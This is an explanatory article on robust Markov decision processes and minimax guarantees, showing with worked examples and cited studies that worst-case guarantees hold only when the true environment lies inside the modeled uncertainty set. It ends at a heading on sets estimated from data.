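# Why worst-case robustness guarantees hold only within the modeled uncertainty set

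## Policies, adversaries and the minimax objective

Worst-case robustness, also called minimax robustness, is a way of choosing how to act when nobody fully knows the environment or the opponent. The designer writes down a set of possibilities, the *uncertainty set*, and looks for the rule of action whose worst result over that set is as good as possible. Statisticians, game theorists, control engineers and machine-learning researchers all use this approach. Its theorems guarantee that the rule achieves at least a certain result, whichever member of the set turns out to be real. A proof that a rule withstands the worst case therefore applies only to the worst case within the set.

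### A van, a garage and one unknown number

A courier owns a van that is in one of two *states* each month, working or broken. When the van is working, the courier has two *actions*, to pay for a service or to skip it. The courier earns 10 (in hundreds of pounds, say) in a working month without a service and 7 in a month with one. If the courier skips the service, the van is broken the next month with probability $p$. We assume that a serviced van is never broken the next month. A broken month costs 20 in repairs and lost work, and the van works again the month after.

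A *policy* is a rule that gives an agent's action, or a probability for each action, from what the agent has observed. "Always service" is a policy, and so is "skip until the first breakdown, then always service". The *transition kernel*, or the dynamics, is the table of probabilities that says which state follows each state and action. In the van's table every entry is 0 or 1 except the two for skipping, which are $p$ and $1-p$. The *return* of a policy is the sum of the rewards it collects, with later rewards discounted: a reward $t$ months away counts for $\gamma^t$ of its face value, where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. (One can read $1-\gamma$ as the chance, each month, that the business closes and earns nothing more.)

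States, actions, rewards, a kernel and a starting point together make a *Markov decision process*. The word "Markov" means that the current state and action are enough to fix the probabilities of the next state. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, writes the expected return of a policy $\pi$ under a kernel $P$ as

$$R(\pi,P)=\mathbb{E}^{\pi,P}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\Big],$$

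where $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at time $t$, and $r$ is the reward.

With $\gamma=0.9$ and a van that starts out working, always servicing returns $7/(1-0.9)=70$, and never servicing returns $(100-180p)/(1+0.9p)$. If the courier estimates $p=0.1$ from the records, never servicing returns about 75 and looks like the better policy. The kernel with $p=0.1$ is the *nominal model*, the courier's single best guess. But the records are short, so $p$ might be 0.3, in which case never servicing returns only about 36.

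Suppose the courier therefore gives up the single guess and admits every kernel with $p$ between 0.05 and 0.3. Call this uncertainty set $\mathcal{P}$. The *minimax objective* is

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{P\in\mathcal{P}}\ R(\pi,P).$$

The inner minimum selects the worst kernel for a given policy, and the outer maximum selects the policy whose worst result is highest. The worst result is 36 for skipping and 70 for servicing, so "always service" is the *minimax policy* and 70 is its *guaranteed value*. No policy guarantees more, because none returns more than 70 if $p$ is 0.3. If the best guess was right, the courier gives up about 5 by always servicing. If the set's upper end were 0.12 instead of 0.3, skipping would be the minimax policy. The figure of 70 also depends on the assumption, shared by every kernel in the set, that a serviced van never breaks.

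A *robust Markov decision process* is a Markov decision process with a set of kernels instead of a single kernel. Most authors describe the inner minimum as the move of a second player, the *adversary* or "nature", who sees the policy and then picks the worst kernel in the set for that policy. The adversary is only a mathematical device for expressing "for every member of the set" in a form that allows the use of game theory.

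The description of the uncertainty set also includes what the adversary may do over time, because the same kernels can produce different worst cases. In Grand-Clément's basic formulation, the adversary fixes one kernel at the start, while the policy can react to everything it observes along the way. One example there has two actions and two possible kernels. Under one kernel, the first action leads to a good state and the second to a bad one; under the other, the outcomes are reversed. A policy that ignores the past can guarantee at most a 50% chance of reaching the good state at each visit. A policy that uses the past can choose at random once, identify the kernel from the outcome, and reach the good state every time after that. It would lose this advantage if the adversary could switch kernels at each step.

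### Equilibrium and exploitability

In a two-player *zero-sum game* whatever one player gains the other loses. Let $u(x,y)$ be the first player's expected payoff when the first player uses strategy $x$ and the second uses $y$ (a strategy is simply a policy for playing a game). A pair $(x^*,y^*)$ is an *equilibrium* if neither player gains by changing strategy alone:

$$u(x,y^*)\ \le\ u(x^*,y^*)\ \le\ u(x^*,y)\qquad\text{for all } x \text{ and } y.$$

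Let $v$ be the middle term, called the value of the game. The right-hand inequality shows that $x^*$ guarantees the first player an expected payoff of at least $v$, whatever the second player does. This holds however skilled the opponent is, even if they know $x^*$ in advance. If the game is symmetric, or the players take turns in each seat, $v$ is zero, so no strategy beats $x^*$ in expectation, although $x^*$ can still lose any single hand. The left-hand inequality shows that $v$ is also the most the first player can guarantee, because the opponent can play $y^*$ to hold every $x$ to at most $v$. An equilibrium strategy is therefore a minimax policy with guaranteed value $v$. In 1928 John von Neumann proved that every finite zero-sum game has an equilibrium pair $(x^*, y^*)$ if the players may randomise.

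*Exploitability* measures how far a strategy falls short of this. It is the amount that a best-responding opponent gains against the strategy, compared with equilibrium play:

$$\text{exploitability}(x)=v-\min_{y}u(x,y).$$

In rock-paper-scissors the equilibrium is to play each move a third of the time, and its exploitability is zero. Someone who plays rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter each, loses on average to an opponent who always plays paper. The opponent wins half the rounds, draws a quarter and loses a quarter, so the strategy's exploitability is a quarter of the stake per round.

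An equilibrium strategy protects against loss but does not exploit an opponent's mistakes. In rock-paper-scissors, playing each move one-third of the time only breaks even on average, even against someone who always plays rock. In a large game, nobody can compute the minimum over all $y$, so researchers search for a strong opponent and report how much it wins. This gives a lower bound on exploitability, so failing to find a strong opponent is weak evidence that exploitability is low.

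### Other adversaries

The courier's problem and the card player's have the same form. Let $U$ be the uncertainty set and $J(\pi,u)$ the expected return of policy $\pi$ when $u$ is the member of $U$ that obtains. The objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{u\in U}\ J(\pi,u).$$

In poker or Go, $u$ is the opponent's strategy, while in a robust Markov decision process it is the transition kernel. *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Herremans, Anwar and Mercelis, 2026) calls the search for the worst kernel the inner problem and the search for the best policy the outer problem, and treats the pair as a zero-sum game.

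An attacker can be modeled the same way. If the attacker can interfere with a robot's actions, $u$ is a rule for interfering, and the reward and the kernel depend on both the attacker's move and the robot's. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Adversarial Perturbations in Action Space* (2024) uses this setup, with a maximum over the robot's policy and a minimum over the attacker's moves at every state. If the attacker tampers with the sensors instead, the robot acts on a false reading $\nu(s)$ within a stated distance of the true state $s$. The physics doesn't change, and $U$ is the set of permitted functions $\nu$.

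These sets have different sources. The rules of a game determine what an opponent may do, although simplifying the game to solve it can change that set. No such rules specify which kernels nature may choose or which sensor readings an attacker may forge. The modeler has to choose those sets, and that choice is an assumption in the mathematics.

### From statistical decisions to trained adversaries

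Abraham Wald brought the minimax idea into statistics. His counterpart to the unknown kernel was an unknown probability distribution behind the data, and his counterpart to the policy was a "decision function", a rule for what to observe and what to conclude. In *Statistical Decision Functions*, Wald (1949) applied theorems about zero-sum games to such problems and proved under fairly weak conditions that minimax solutions exist. The book of the same title, Wald (1950), defines a minimax solution as one that minimises the maximum risk over the distributions under consideration, where risk is expected loss plus the cost of experimentation. Wald thought this generally reasonable when the experimenter has no known prior, meaning no probabilities for the candidate distributions themselves. The book also shows that, under weak restrictions, the minimax solution is the best response to the *least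 favourable* prior, so a worst-case reasoner behaves like someone with particular, pessimistic beliefs about which candidate is the true one.

Decisions that unfold over many steps came later. J. K. Satia and R. L. Lave studied Markov decision processes with uncertain kernels in 1973, but the subject took its present shape some thirty years afterwards. Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, a report that became Iyengar's 2005 journal article, starts from a practical complaint. Analysts estimate kernels from historical data and then compute the best policy as though the estimate were exact, although that policy can be quite sensitive to small errors. The remedy is to attach to each state $s$ and action $a$ a set $\mathcal{P}(s,a)$ of possible next-state distributions, and to compute the value of each state by the recursion

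$$V(s)=\max_{a}\ \min_{p\in\mathcal{P}(s,a)}\ \sum_{s'}p(s')\big[r(s,a,s')+\gamma V(s')\big].$$

Robust dynamic programming values each state by its immediate reward plus the value of what follows, as ordinary dynamic programming does, but adds a small minimisation over the adversary's choices for each state and action. It gives the right answer only under *rectangularity*, the assumption that the adversary's choice at one state and action does not limit its choices elsewhere.

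Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005), in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, independently reached a similar recursion. They built their uncertainty sets from the statistics of the data and showed that robustness then adds almost no computation. In their path-planning example, the robust strategy gave a much better worst-case expected travel time than the classical one, even when they had only crudely guessed the level of uncertainty. Their shorter conference paper, *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, states that the solutions tolerate arbitrary changes to the transition probabilities as long as the probabilities stay "within given sets".

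Both recursions need explicit uncertainty sets. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns a policy from experience without an accurate description of its environment, so it needed a different method, and one came from control engineering. Engineers working on H-infinity control had long treated model error as an outside force disturbing a correct model. Morimoto and Doya (2005), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into a game between an "actor", which learns to control the system, and a "disturber", which learns to upset it. The disturber's force has no hard limit, but the actor's reward includes a bonus that grows with the square of the disturbance, which penalises the disturber more for pushing harder.

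In Morimoto and Doya's earlier conference version, both a robust and a standard controller learned to swing up a simulated pendulum weighing 1 kg, with a friction coefficient of 0.01. The standard controller needed fewer swings. When the weight rose to 3 kg and the friction coefficient to 0.3, the robust controller still succeeded and the standard one failed.

*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) applied the idea to neural networks and simulated walking, hopping and swimming robots. The adversary is a second network that applies forces to chosen points on the robot's body, such as a walker's feet, and its reward is the negative of the robot's. Training alternates between improving the robot's policy while the adversary's is fixed and improving the adversary's while the robot's is fixed. The designers choose the points and the maximum force, and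 these choices define the uncertainty set.

Even with no disturbance at test time, the best adversarially trained policy scored higher than the best ordinary one on the simulated cheetah (5,444 against 5,093) and the two-legged walker, though marginally lower on the hopper and the swimmer. Pinto and colleagues also varied the robots' mass and the friction of the ground, which had stayed constant throughout training. For most combinations of the two, the adversarially trained hopper and cheetah earned markedly more than the baseline. They had expected this, reasoning that high friction acts much like an extra force at the point of contact. The experiments supported this hypothesis, but no theorem established it.

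A trained adversary may also miss the worst disturbances in the uncertainty set. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula* (2023) points out that the equilibrium of such a game can be prohibitively hard to find with deep networks. If training does not find it, the robot has faced only the worst disturbances that training discovered. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) still begins from the same zero-sum game.

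Herremans and colleagues apply the adversary after training. They leave the trained policy unchanged and, before each action, use a learned model of the environment to predict a few steps ahead, shifting each predicted state towards the least valuable state within a fixed radius. On the simulated hopper with an altered torso mass, robustness improved as the radius increased to about 0.075, but performance had declined at a radius of 0.12. They acknowledge that the method has no formal guarantees.

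## The guarantee as a conditional statement

The courier's 70 and the card player's break-even result are two instances of one theorem, which covers every minimax policy and takes a few lines to prove. In the earlier notation, with uncertainty set $U$ and expected return $J(\pi,u)$, let $\pi^*$ be the minimax policy and $v^*=\min_{u\in U}J(\pi^*,u)$ its guaranteed value. Write $u_0$ for the kernel, disturbance or opponent that the policy actually meets. Then

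$$u_0\in U\quad\Longrightarrow\quad J(\pi^*,u_0)\ \ge\ v^*.$$

The guarantee follows from the definition of $v^*$ as the smallest value of $J(\pi^*,u)$ over all $u$ in $U$. If $u_0$ is in $U$, then $J(\pi^*,u_0)$ is one of these values, so it cannot be smaller than $v^*$.

The proof uses membership once, to place $J(\pi^*,u_0)$ in the collection. Without membership nothing follows. One could replace the returns at every point outside $U$ with any numbers at all, and $\pi^*$, $v^*$ and every step of the calculation would stay the same. The calculation therefore carries no information about what happens out there. (Bounds that reach past the set need a further assumption, such as a limit on how fast the return can change.)

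Most authors state the condition openly. According to *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (2026), the minimax policy achieves at least the guaranteed value for any "admissible" kernel, meaning any kernel in the set. Kurtz and van Parys (2026), in *Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization*, write the guarantee as an implication, as above, but for costs instead of returns. They call the bound "best possible by construction" and the worst-case cost beyond the chosen radius "uncontrolled". *Bounding the Difference between the Values of Robust and Non-Robust Markov Decision Problems* (2023) assumes that the ambiguity set contains the true kernel. *Online Robust Planning under Model Uncertainty* (2025) makes an equivalent assumption by limiting the distance between the true kernel and the estimate. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2007), in *Selected topics in robust convex optimization*, write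 that decision makers are responsible for the consequences "when, and only when, the actual data is within this set". If the modeler estimates the set from data, the condition, and therefore the guarantee, may hold only with some stated probability.

### A sure payment and a gamble

A smaller example than the courier's shows how the guarantee depends on its condition. Action A always returns 0.6. Action B returns 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, so its expected return is $p$. If the modeler believes that $p$ lies in $[0.7, 0.9]$, B's worst-case expected return is 0.7, which beats 0.6, so B is the minimax choice with a guaranteed value of 0.7. Randomizing between the two actions doesn't help, because the worst-case expected return of any mixture lies between 0.6 and 0.7.

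If the true $p$ is 0.4, B yields 0.4, which is less than both the guaranteed 0.7 and the 0.6 that A would have yielded, even though the modeler calculated correctly. A value outside the interval does not always cause a loss. If $p$ is 0.95, B yields 0.95. If $p$ is 0.65, B falls short of its guaranteed value but is still better than A.

The obvious fix is to widen the interval. With $[0.5, 0.9]$, B's worst return drops to 0.5, so the choice becomes A, which guarantees 0.6. A true $p$ of 0.4 now does no harm even though it is still outside the interval, because A's return does not depend on $p$. But if $p$ is 0.8, A earns 0.2 less than B would have.

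Widening the set to $[0, 1]$ covers every possible value of $p$. The choice is still A and the guaranteed value is still 0.6. But widening the set along one dimension leaves the others unchanged, so the guarantee still depends entirely on A's payment, which the model treats as certain and nobody has examined. If whoever pays for A defaults, the minimax policy earns nothing, while someone who trusted a best guess of $p=0.8$ and chose B would have earned 0.8 on average if that guess was right. Outside its set, a minimax policy can do worse than a policy tuned to a single model, and here it does worse because the modeler was so cautious about $p$.

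The guarantee depends even on the starting state. Grand-Clément gives an example with two possible starting states, in which the same unknown probability governs the transitions out of both. If the process is equally likely to start in either state, the minimax policy guarantees an expected return of 1/4. If the process always starts in the second state and the set of kernels stays the same, that policy's worst return is −1/2, although another policy guarantees 0 from there.

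### What a wider set costs

Enlarging a set can never raise the guaranteed value, because for every policy the minimum now runs over more cases. The example also shows a loss in what the policy earns when conditions are not adversarial. Xu and Mannor, in *The Robustness-Performance Tradeoff in Markov Decision Processes*, warn that worst-case planning may give "mediocre performance" under all possible parameters, and they measured the trade-off on a machine-maintenance problem. At each stage the operator either replaces the machine at a known cost or keeps it running at a cost known only to within an interval, which is wider for more worn machines. The plan that was best for the nominal costs had a total cost of 16.79 under those costs and 29.28 in the worst case. The minimax plan cost 18.76 and 25.68, respectively. The operator thus pays about 12% more under the nominal costs to save about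 12% in the worst case. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how likely the worst case is, which the uncertainty set does not specify.

The loss can be much larger than 12%. *Flexible Near Optimal Policies under Model Uncertainty* (2026) points out that a worst-case objective, like an average over models, can favor a policy far below the optimum under some model in the set. The guaranteed value also doesn't always determine which policy to use. Abate, Badings and colleagues (2025), in *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes*, note that several policies may tie in the worst case but differ in all other cases. With $p$ in $[0.6, 0.9]$, A and B both guarantee 0.6, yet B is better for every $p$ above 0.6. Abate and colleagues therefore also require the policy to do as well as possible when the transition probabilities are not fully adversarial.

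A policy that is optimal for a model performs at least as well under that model as any other policy. Some experiments still seem to show robustness without any loss of performance. *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning Through Monte-Carlo Planning* (2026) tested planners on Frozen Lake, a simulated walk across ice in which each move may fail with some "slip" probability. When the true slip probability was 0.3, as the planners had assumed, the ordinary planner reached the goal 10% of the time, while two of the three robust versions reached it 35% and 32% of the time. The most likely explanation is that the ordinary planner had not found the best policy for its own model, and that robust planning happened to compensate for a poor search.

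Wider sets protect against more, but a set that contains every imaginable environment gives no basis for choosing a policy. In the two-action example, let $p$ be anything from 0 to 1 and let A's payment be anything from 0 to 0.6. Both actions, and every mixture of them, now have a worst return of 0. Every policy is therefore a minimax policy, and the guaranteed value is 0, which was clear without the calculation. In general, a set this wide contains, for each policy, an environment in which that policy does as badly as possible, so all policies have the same worst-case return.

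An uncertainty set can become useless well before it contains every possible distribution. Kurtz and van Parys consider a firm that places a delivery hub to minimise the average squared distance to its customers. The firm has a forecast of where customers will be, and its uncertainty set contains every distribution reachable from that forecast by moving customers, on average, no further than a small radius. If the region has no boundary, the adversary can leave almost everyone in place and send a tiny fraction of customers enormously far away. The average distance moved stays small, but the average squared distance to the hub grows without limit, so for any radius above zero the worst-case cost is infinite wherever the hub stands. Kurtz and van Parys argue that modern machine-learning predictions often put decision makers in a similar position. The predictions are usually accurate, but their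 provable error bounds are so loose that the resulting set is "practically useless".

A few guarantees hold in every possible world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes equipping AI systems with proofs of safety relative to a mathematical model of the world. It ranks approaches to world modeling, and the top-ranked approach uses no world model, only specifications that must hold in all possible worlds. The paper also observes that without a world model one can verify only how a system's outputs relate to its inputs. One could prove, for instance, that a drug-dosing program never prescribes more than 5 milligrams, but not that 5 milligrams is harmless, because that depends on the patient.

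### From the theorem to a robust system

People who call a system robust usually mean that it will do well in use, and the theorem alone does not give them that. To get from "the theorem holds" to "this system is robust" they need four premises:

1. The true environment or opponent is in the set.
2. The designers really solved the worst case over the set.
3. The return measures what matters.
4. The system that runs is the one that the designers analyzed.

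The true environment must stay in the set for as long as the system runs. An article from the University of York describes an autonomous vehicle that engineers have validated for particular environmental conditions and sensors, and which must keep checking on the road whether those conditions still hold. Deployment may change them. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of human drivers who get used to autonomous vehicles and become more aggressive around them. They also show that if the world model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each step, a proof about $n$ steps supports a confidence of only $(1-\epsilon)^n$. With $\epsilon$ at one in a thousand and a thousand steps, that is 37%.

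Solving the worst case involves an inner search for the worst member of the set and an outer search for the best policy. Designers who miss a better policy still have a valid guarantee, though a lower one than they could have had, as long as they compute their own policy's worst return correctly. If they miss the worst member of the set, the worst-case return they report is too high to be a valid guarantee. Training against a learned adversary, as Pinto and colleagues did with their walking robots, risks this second error.

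The theorem concerns the expected return. With $p=0.8$, action B has an expected return of 0.8 but a return of zero one time in five, which matters to someone who can play only once. The reward may also leave out a harm, in which case a policy can achieve its full guaranteed value while causing that harm.

The last premise fails when the software or the machine differs from its description. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, gives the example of proofs about neural networks that treat the computer's rounded numbers as exact real numbers. Hatfield-Dodds suggests that anyone who has encountered a numerical bug knows this assumption is false.

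A *failure inside the set* is a loss in a case the formulation allowed, which happens because the designers did not find or did not solve the worst case. A *failure outside the set* is a loss in a case the formulation did not allow. Suppose the stated interval is $[0.5, 0.9]$, but a careless solver tries only $p=0.7$ and $p=0.9$ and reports that B guarantees 0.7. If the true $p$ is 0.5, B yields 0.5, a failure inside the set that a better search would have prevented. If the stated interval is instead $[0.7, 0.9]$ and the true $p$ is 0.5, B still yields 0.5, but the failure is outside the set and more computing power would not have helped. Because the payments look the same in both cases, telling them apart requires comparing the true $p$ with the stated interval. A single payment of zero is not evidence of either failure, since B is a gamble.

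### The case for a conditional guarantee

These limits are no reason to prefer a policy tuned to a single model. That policy is guaranteed to earn its predicted return only if the model is exactly right, which is almost certainly false. This is the same theorem applied to an uncertainty set with one member. With a larger set around the same model, the guarantee depends on a weaker condition that may well be true.

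The difference can be as large as the problem permits. *Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* (2021) proves that there is a decision process with only two candidate kernels in which the policy tuned to one of them has a worst-case return lower than the minimax policy's by an amount of order $1/(1-\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Bounded rewards cannot add up to more than a multiple of $1/(1-\gamma)$, so in the worst case the tuned policy is, up to a constant factor, no better than an arbitrary one. The proof does not establish how common such processes are, but a similar failure occurred in a gambling task in *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning Through Monte-Carlo Planning*, where a player bets repeatedly to reach a target sum. When the ordinary planner assumed at least an even chance of winning each bet, it chose one large bet, which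 failed badly when the true chance was lower. The robust planners spread their money over smaller bets.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply more generally that any strategy for building safe AI rests on beliefs about the world that could be wrong, and that a world model "simply makes these assumptions explicit". Hatfield-Dodds answers that a proof relative to a world model only moves the problem, because somebody must still show that the model matches reality well enough. Hatfield-Dodds thinks the time would be better spent asking directly what could go wrong and why. One proposal would have required DNA-synthesis machines to prove that their products are safe for humans. Hatfield-Dodds thinks such a proof would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

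A stated uncertainty set gives critics a definite claim to challenge. A colleague who reads "$p$ is between 0.7 and 0.9" can ask where the 0.7 came from. But the same colleague may never think to ask about A's 0.6, because the modeler did not list it as uncertain. Finding that omission takes the kind of direct questioning that Hatfield-Dodds recommends, and it has to happen before anyone computes a worst case.

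## The shape and size of the set

The courier's uncertainty set was an interval for one probability. A realistic model has thousands of next-state distributions, too many to choose an interval for each probability. Modelers usually include every distribution within a chosen distance, or radius, of the nominal one, and most define a separate ball for each state-action pair, as rectangularity requires. The radius determines how much error the set allows, while the kinds of error it allows depend on how distance is measured.

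### Four distances

Fix a state and an action. Let $\bar q$ be the nominal distribution over the next state and $q$ a candidate for the true one. *Total variation*,

$$d_{TV}(q,\bar q)=\tfrac12\sum_{s'}|q(s')-\bar q(s')|,$$

is the amount of probability one has to move to turn $\bar q$ into $q$. A ball of radius $R$ lets the adversary take up to $R$ of probability away from the best next states and give it to the worst state in the model. *Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2023) also considers a relative of this set, the contamination model, in which the next state follows $\bar q$ with probability $1-R$ and an arbitrary distribution with probability $R$.

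The *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence, depends on ratios of probabilities instead of differences:

$$D_{KL}(q\,\|\,\bar q)=\sum_{s'}q(s')\log\frac{q(s')}{\bar q(s')}.$$

Around a fair coin, a KL set of radius 0.1 includes any probability of heads from about 0.28 to 0.72. *Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with an Adversarial Auxiliary Model* (2024) calls the KL set a common choice because the true uncertainty set is "often not known or ill-defined". That explains why some default is needed, but not why the KL set is preferable to other defaults.

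The *Wasserstein distance* takes account of how far apart the outcomes themselves are. If $d(x,y)$ is the distance between outcomes $x$ and $y$, and $\theta$ is a plan for moving probability from $\bar q$ to $q$, then

$$W(q,\bar q)=\min_{\theta}\ \sum_{x,y}\theta(x,y)\,d(x,y).$$

The adversary may move a lot of probability a short way or a little probability a long way. If the outcome is tomorrow's demand, a radius of one unit allows a 1% chance that demand is 100 units higher than forecast. The adversary used this freedom earlier to place a few customers enormously far from the delivery hub. The modeler has to choose the distance $d$, which is easy for demand or position but arbitrary between states such as "working" and "broken".

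When the error is in a sensor, modelers usually draw a ball around the true state $s$ itself. The most common one,

$$B(s)=\{\hat s:\ \|\hat s-s\|_\infty\le\epsilon\},$$

lets every reading be wrong by up to $\epsilon$ at once.

The choice of distance can change which policy has the better worst-case return. In the courier's nominal model, a van breaks with probability 0.1 after a skipped service and never after a service. Suppose the uncertainty set is a ball around each of these two distributions, and repairs always work. With total variation and a radius of 0.05, the probability of a breakdown can rise to 0.15 for an unserviced van and 0.05 for a serviced one. The worst-case return is then about 64 for never servicing and 58 for always servicing, so the courier should skip service. A KL ball with a radius of about 0.012 also lets the first probability rise to 0.15, but a serviced van still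 never breaks. The worst-case return is still about 64 for never servicing but is now 70 for always servicing, so the courier should service the van.

### Events the nominal model rules out

The way the KL divergence treats zeros explains why the serviced van never breaks. The *support* of a distribution is the set of outcomes with probability above zero. If $q$ gives some probability to a state outside the support of $\bar q$, the sum contains a term with a zero in the denominator. That term is infinite, so no set with a finite radius includes $q$. *ReFORM* (2026), a paper on learning policies from recorded data, proves the same fact for distributions over actions.

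A larger radius does not help. *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (Wang, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) proves that the worst case stops changing once the radius reaches $\log(1/p_{\min})$, where $p_{\min}$ is the smallest positive probability in the nominal model. At that radius and above, the worst case is that the worst next state in the nominal support occurs every time. For the van this radius is $\log 10$, or about 2.3. It lets the adversary break an unserviced van every time, but no finite radius lets it break a serviced one.

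*Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP* (2025) notes that any transition certain in the nominal model stays certain throughout a KL set. The same holds for sets based on the $\chi^2$ distance, another common choice. A KL ball around a deterministic simulator therefore contains only that simulator, so robust training against it is the same as ordinary training.

An event too rare to appear in the model can still determine the long-run average reward. *Vector Bellman Theory for Multichain Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (Wang and Atia, 2026) gives an example in which a state with reward 0 leads, with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step, to a permanent state with reward 1. The long-run average reward is 1 for every positive $\varepsilon$, however small, and 0 if $\varepsilon$ is exactly zero. If the two rewards are swapped, the example describes a machine that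 works well until an accident destroys it. A model without the accident gives an average of 1 when the true average is 0, although the two models differ by only $\varepsilon$ in total variation.

The modeler can avoid the problem within the KL framework in two ways, both with drawbacks. One is to reverse the arguments of the divergence, which is not symmetric. $D_{KL}(\bar q\,\|\,q)$ stays finite when $q$ adds new events, and a ball of radius 0.01 defined in this order allows a serviced van to break with probability up to about 0.01. The other is to give every listed transition a small nominal probability. If the nominal model has a serviced van breaking one month in a thousand, a radius of about 0.15 in the usual order extends this to one month in twenty. But the same radius allows an unserviced van to break with probability 0.3, so protecting against the rare event makes the model much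 more pessimistic about the common one.

A simulator that adds normally distributed noise rules out no outcomes, but the KL radius still limits how far the distribution can shift. *ReFORM* gives the example of two normal distributions with variance 1 and means $\mu$ apart, whose KL divergence is $\mu^2/2$. A radius of 2 therefore allows the mean to shift by up to two standard deviations, and a shift of ten standard deviations needs a radius of 50.

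Total variation does let the adversary create transitions, but only to states the modeler listed. In the courier's model, the adversary can make a serviced van break down, but it can't have the van stolen because the model has no state for theft.

Allowing new transitions also makes learning harder. An agent that learns by acting in the nominal environment never visits states that are unreachable there, so it cannot learn how bad they are. *Sample-Efficient Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Online Interaction* (2025) therefore assumes, for its total-variation results, that the model contains failure states with a value of zero. It needs no such assumption for KL sets, which it describes as free from the support issue, because these sets exclude transitions that are impossible in the nominal environment.

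Wasserstein balls can reach outcomes that nobody has recorded, which can make a planner very cautious about rare extremes. *On Over-Conservatism Under Low-Probability Extreme Events* (2026) counters this by adding a KL term. Its set contains every distribution $P$ with

$$(1-\beta)\,W(P,\hat P)+\beta\,D_{KL}(P\,\|\,\hat P)\le\rho,$$

where $\hat P$ is the distribution of the recorded data. Its first lemma shows that if $\beta$ is above zero, the adversary can only reweight the recorded data points. A $\beta$ of one in a million is enough to remove every unrecorded event from the set.

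### From tolerances to a radius

An engineer may know that a motor is accurate to within 5%, or a manager that demand will be within five orders a day of the forecast, but nobody knows a KL divergence in this way. In *Robust Markov Decision Processes on Continuous State Spaces*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) give the example of a warehouse whose customers' orders follow a Poisson distribution, which has a single parameter, the average rate. They point out that even if the company knows how far the true rate can be from the simulated one, it is still unclear what radius to use for the KL uncertainty set, because the same difference in rates can produce divergences that differ by orders of magnitude.

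The divergence of a Poisson distribution with rate $\lambda'$ from one with rate $\lambda$ is $\lambda'\log(\lambda'/\lambda)-\lambda'+\lambda$. If the true rate is five orders a day above the simulated rate, the divergence is 5.75 for a product with a simulated rate of 1 and 0.0125 for a product with a simulated rate of 1,000. A radius of 5.75 for both products would admit errors of more than 100 orders a day in the fast-selling one, while a radius of 0.0125 would exclude all but tiny errors in the slow one. Even a radius correctly converted from orders a day to divergence admits many distributions that are not Poisson.

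Li and colleagues propose building the set from named situations instead. The modeler describes a few demand regimes, such as low, normal and peak season, each with its own kernel $P_k$. At each state the set contains the mixtures $\sum_k w_k P_k$ with nonnegative weights $w_k$ that add up to 1. The size of the set then depends on how much the regimes differ, and a manager who knows nothing about divergences can check the list of regimes.

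The guarantee covers only the listed demand regimes and their mixtures, none of which has a higher average demand than the peak regime. Strictly speaking, the set also leaves out Poisson distributions with rates between the listed ones, because a mixture of two different Poisson distributions is not itself Poisson.

The support problem can also arise here. In another example from Li and colleagues, a drone flies in changing wind, and the adversary chooses the distribution of wind conditions from a divergence ball around the historical one. To make this computable, they draw $K$ wind conditions from the historical distribution and let the adversary reweight those. The approximation improves as $K$ grows, but for any given sample the adversary cannot put weight on a gust that was not drawn.

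### One radius for every sensor

A ball around the observed state has a similar difficulty, because it uses one number $\epsilon$ to bound errors in heights, angles and velocities. *Beyond L∞-Norm Sets* (Chen, Liu and Katz, 2026) tested a trained policy for the Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, by adding a constant error to one observed quantity at a time. Without any error, the policy collected an average total reward of 3,548 over 20 episodes. An error of 0.4 in the torso's angle left the reward about the same, at 3,584, but an error of 0.4 in the torso's angular velocity reduced it to 415.

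The ranking of the sensors also depends on the size of the error. At 0.2, an error in the robot's height did the most damage, reducing the reward to 2,169, while an error in the angular velocity hardly affected it (3,396). Because these errors were constant, the results do not show the worst that an attacker could do within the same limit.

The loss from sensor errors depends as much on the policy as on the sensor. On a simulated cheetah with $\epsilon=0.2$, one policy lost 399 of its discounted return of about 422 under the strongest of four attacks. A policy trained to resist sensor errors lost 12 of about 349.

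Chen and colleagues replace the single $\epsilon$ with a width $r_i(s)$ for each observed quantity $i$, which changes with the state:

$$B_r(s)=\{\hat s:\ |\hat s_i-s_i|<r_i(s)\ \text{for every } i\}.$$

A robot about to fall can tolerate less error than one standing firmly, so it should have a smaller set. One method maximizes the average width of the sets over the states the policy visits, while requiring that the worst attack reduce discounted return by at most a chosen amount $\beta$. This problem can't be solved exactly because an attack changes which states the robot visits. The method therefore uses the states that the undisturbed policy visits and adds a penalty for attacks that change the policy's behavior a lot. The resulting sets are narrow where the policy is sensitive.

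In 48 tests, covering three robots, four training methods and four values of $\beta$, the largest loss from the four attacks stayed within $\beta$ 77% of the time and within $1.25\beta$ 85% of the time. The largest loss across all tests was 128, for a policy controlling a two-legged walker, when $\beta$ was 40. A stronger attack might have found more failures.

Chen and colleagues use these sets only to evaluate finished policies. The widths describe how much error a policy can tolerate. The error a real sensor produces varies by sensor and has to be measured.

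### Sets estimated from data

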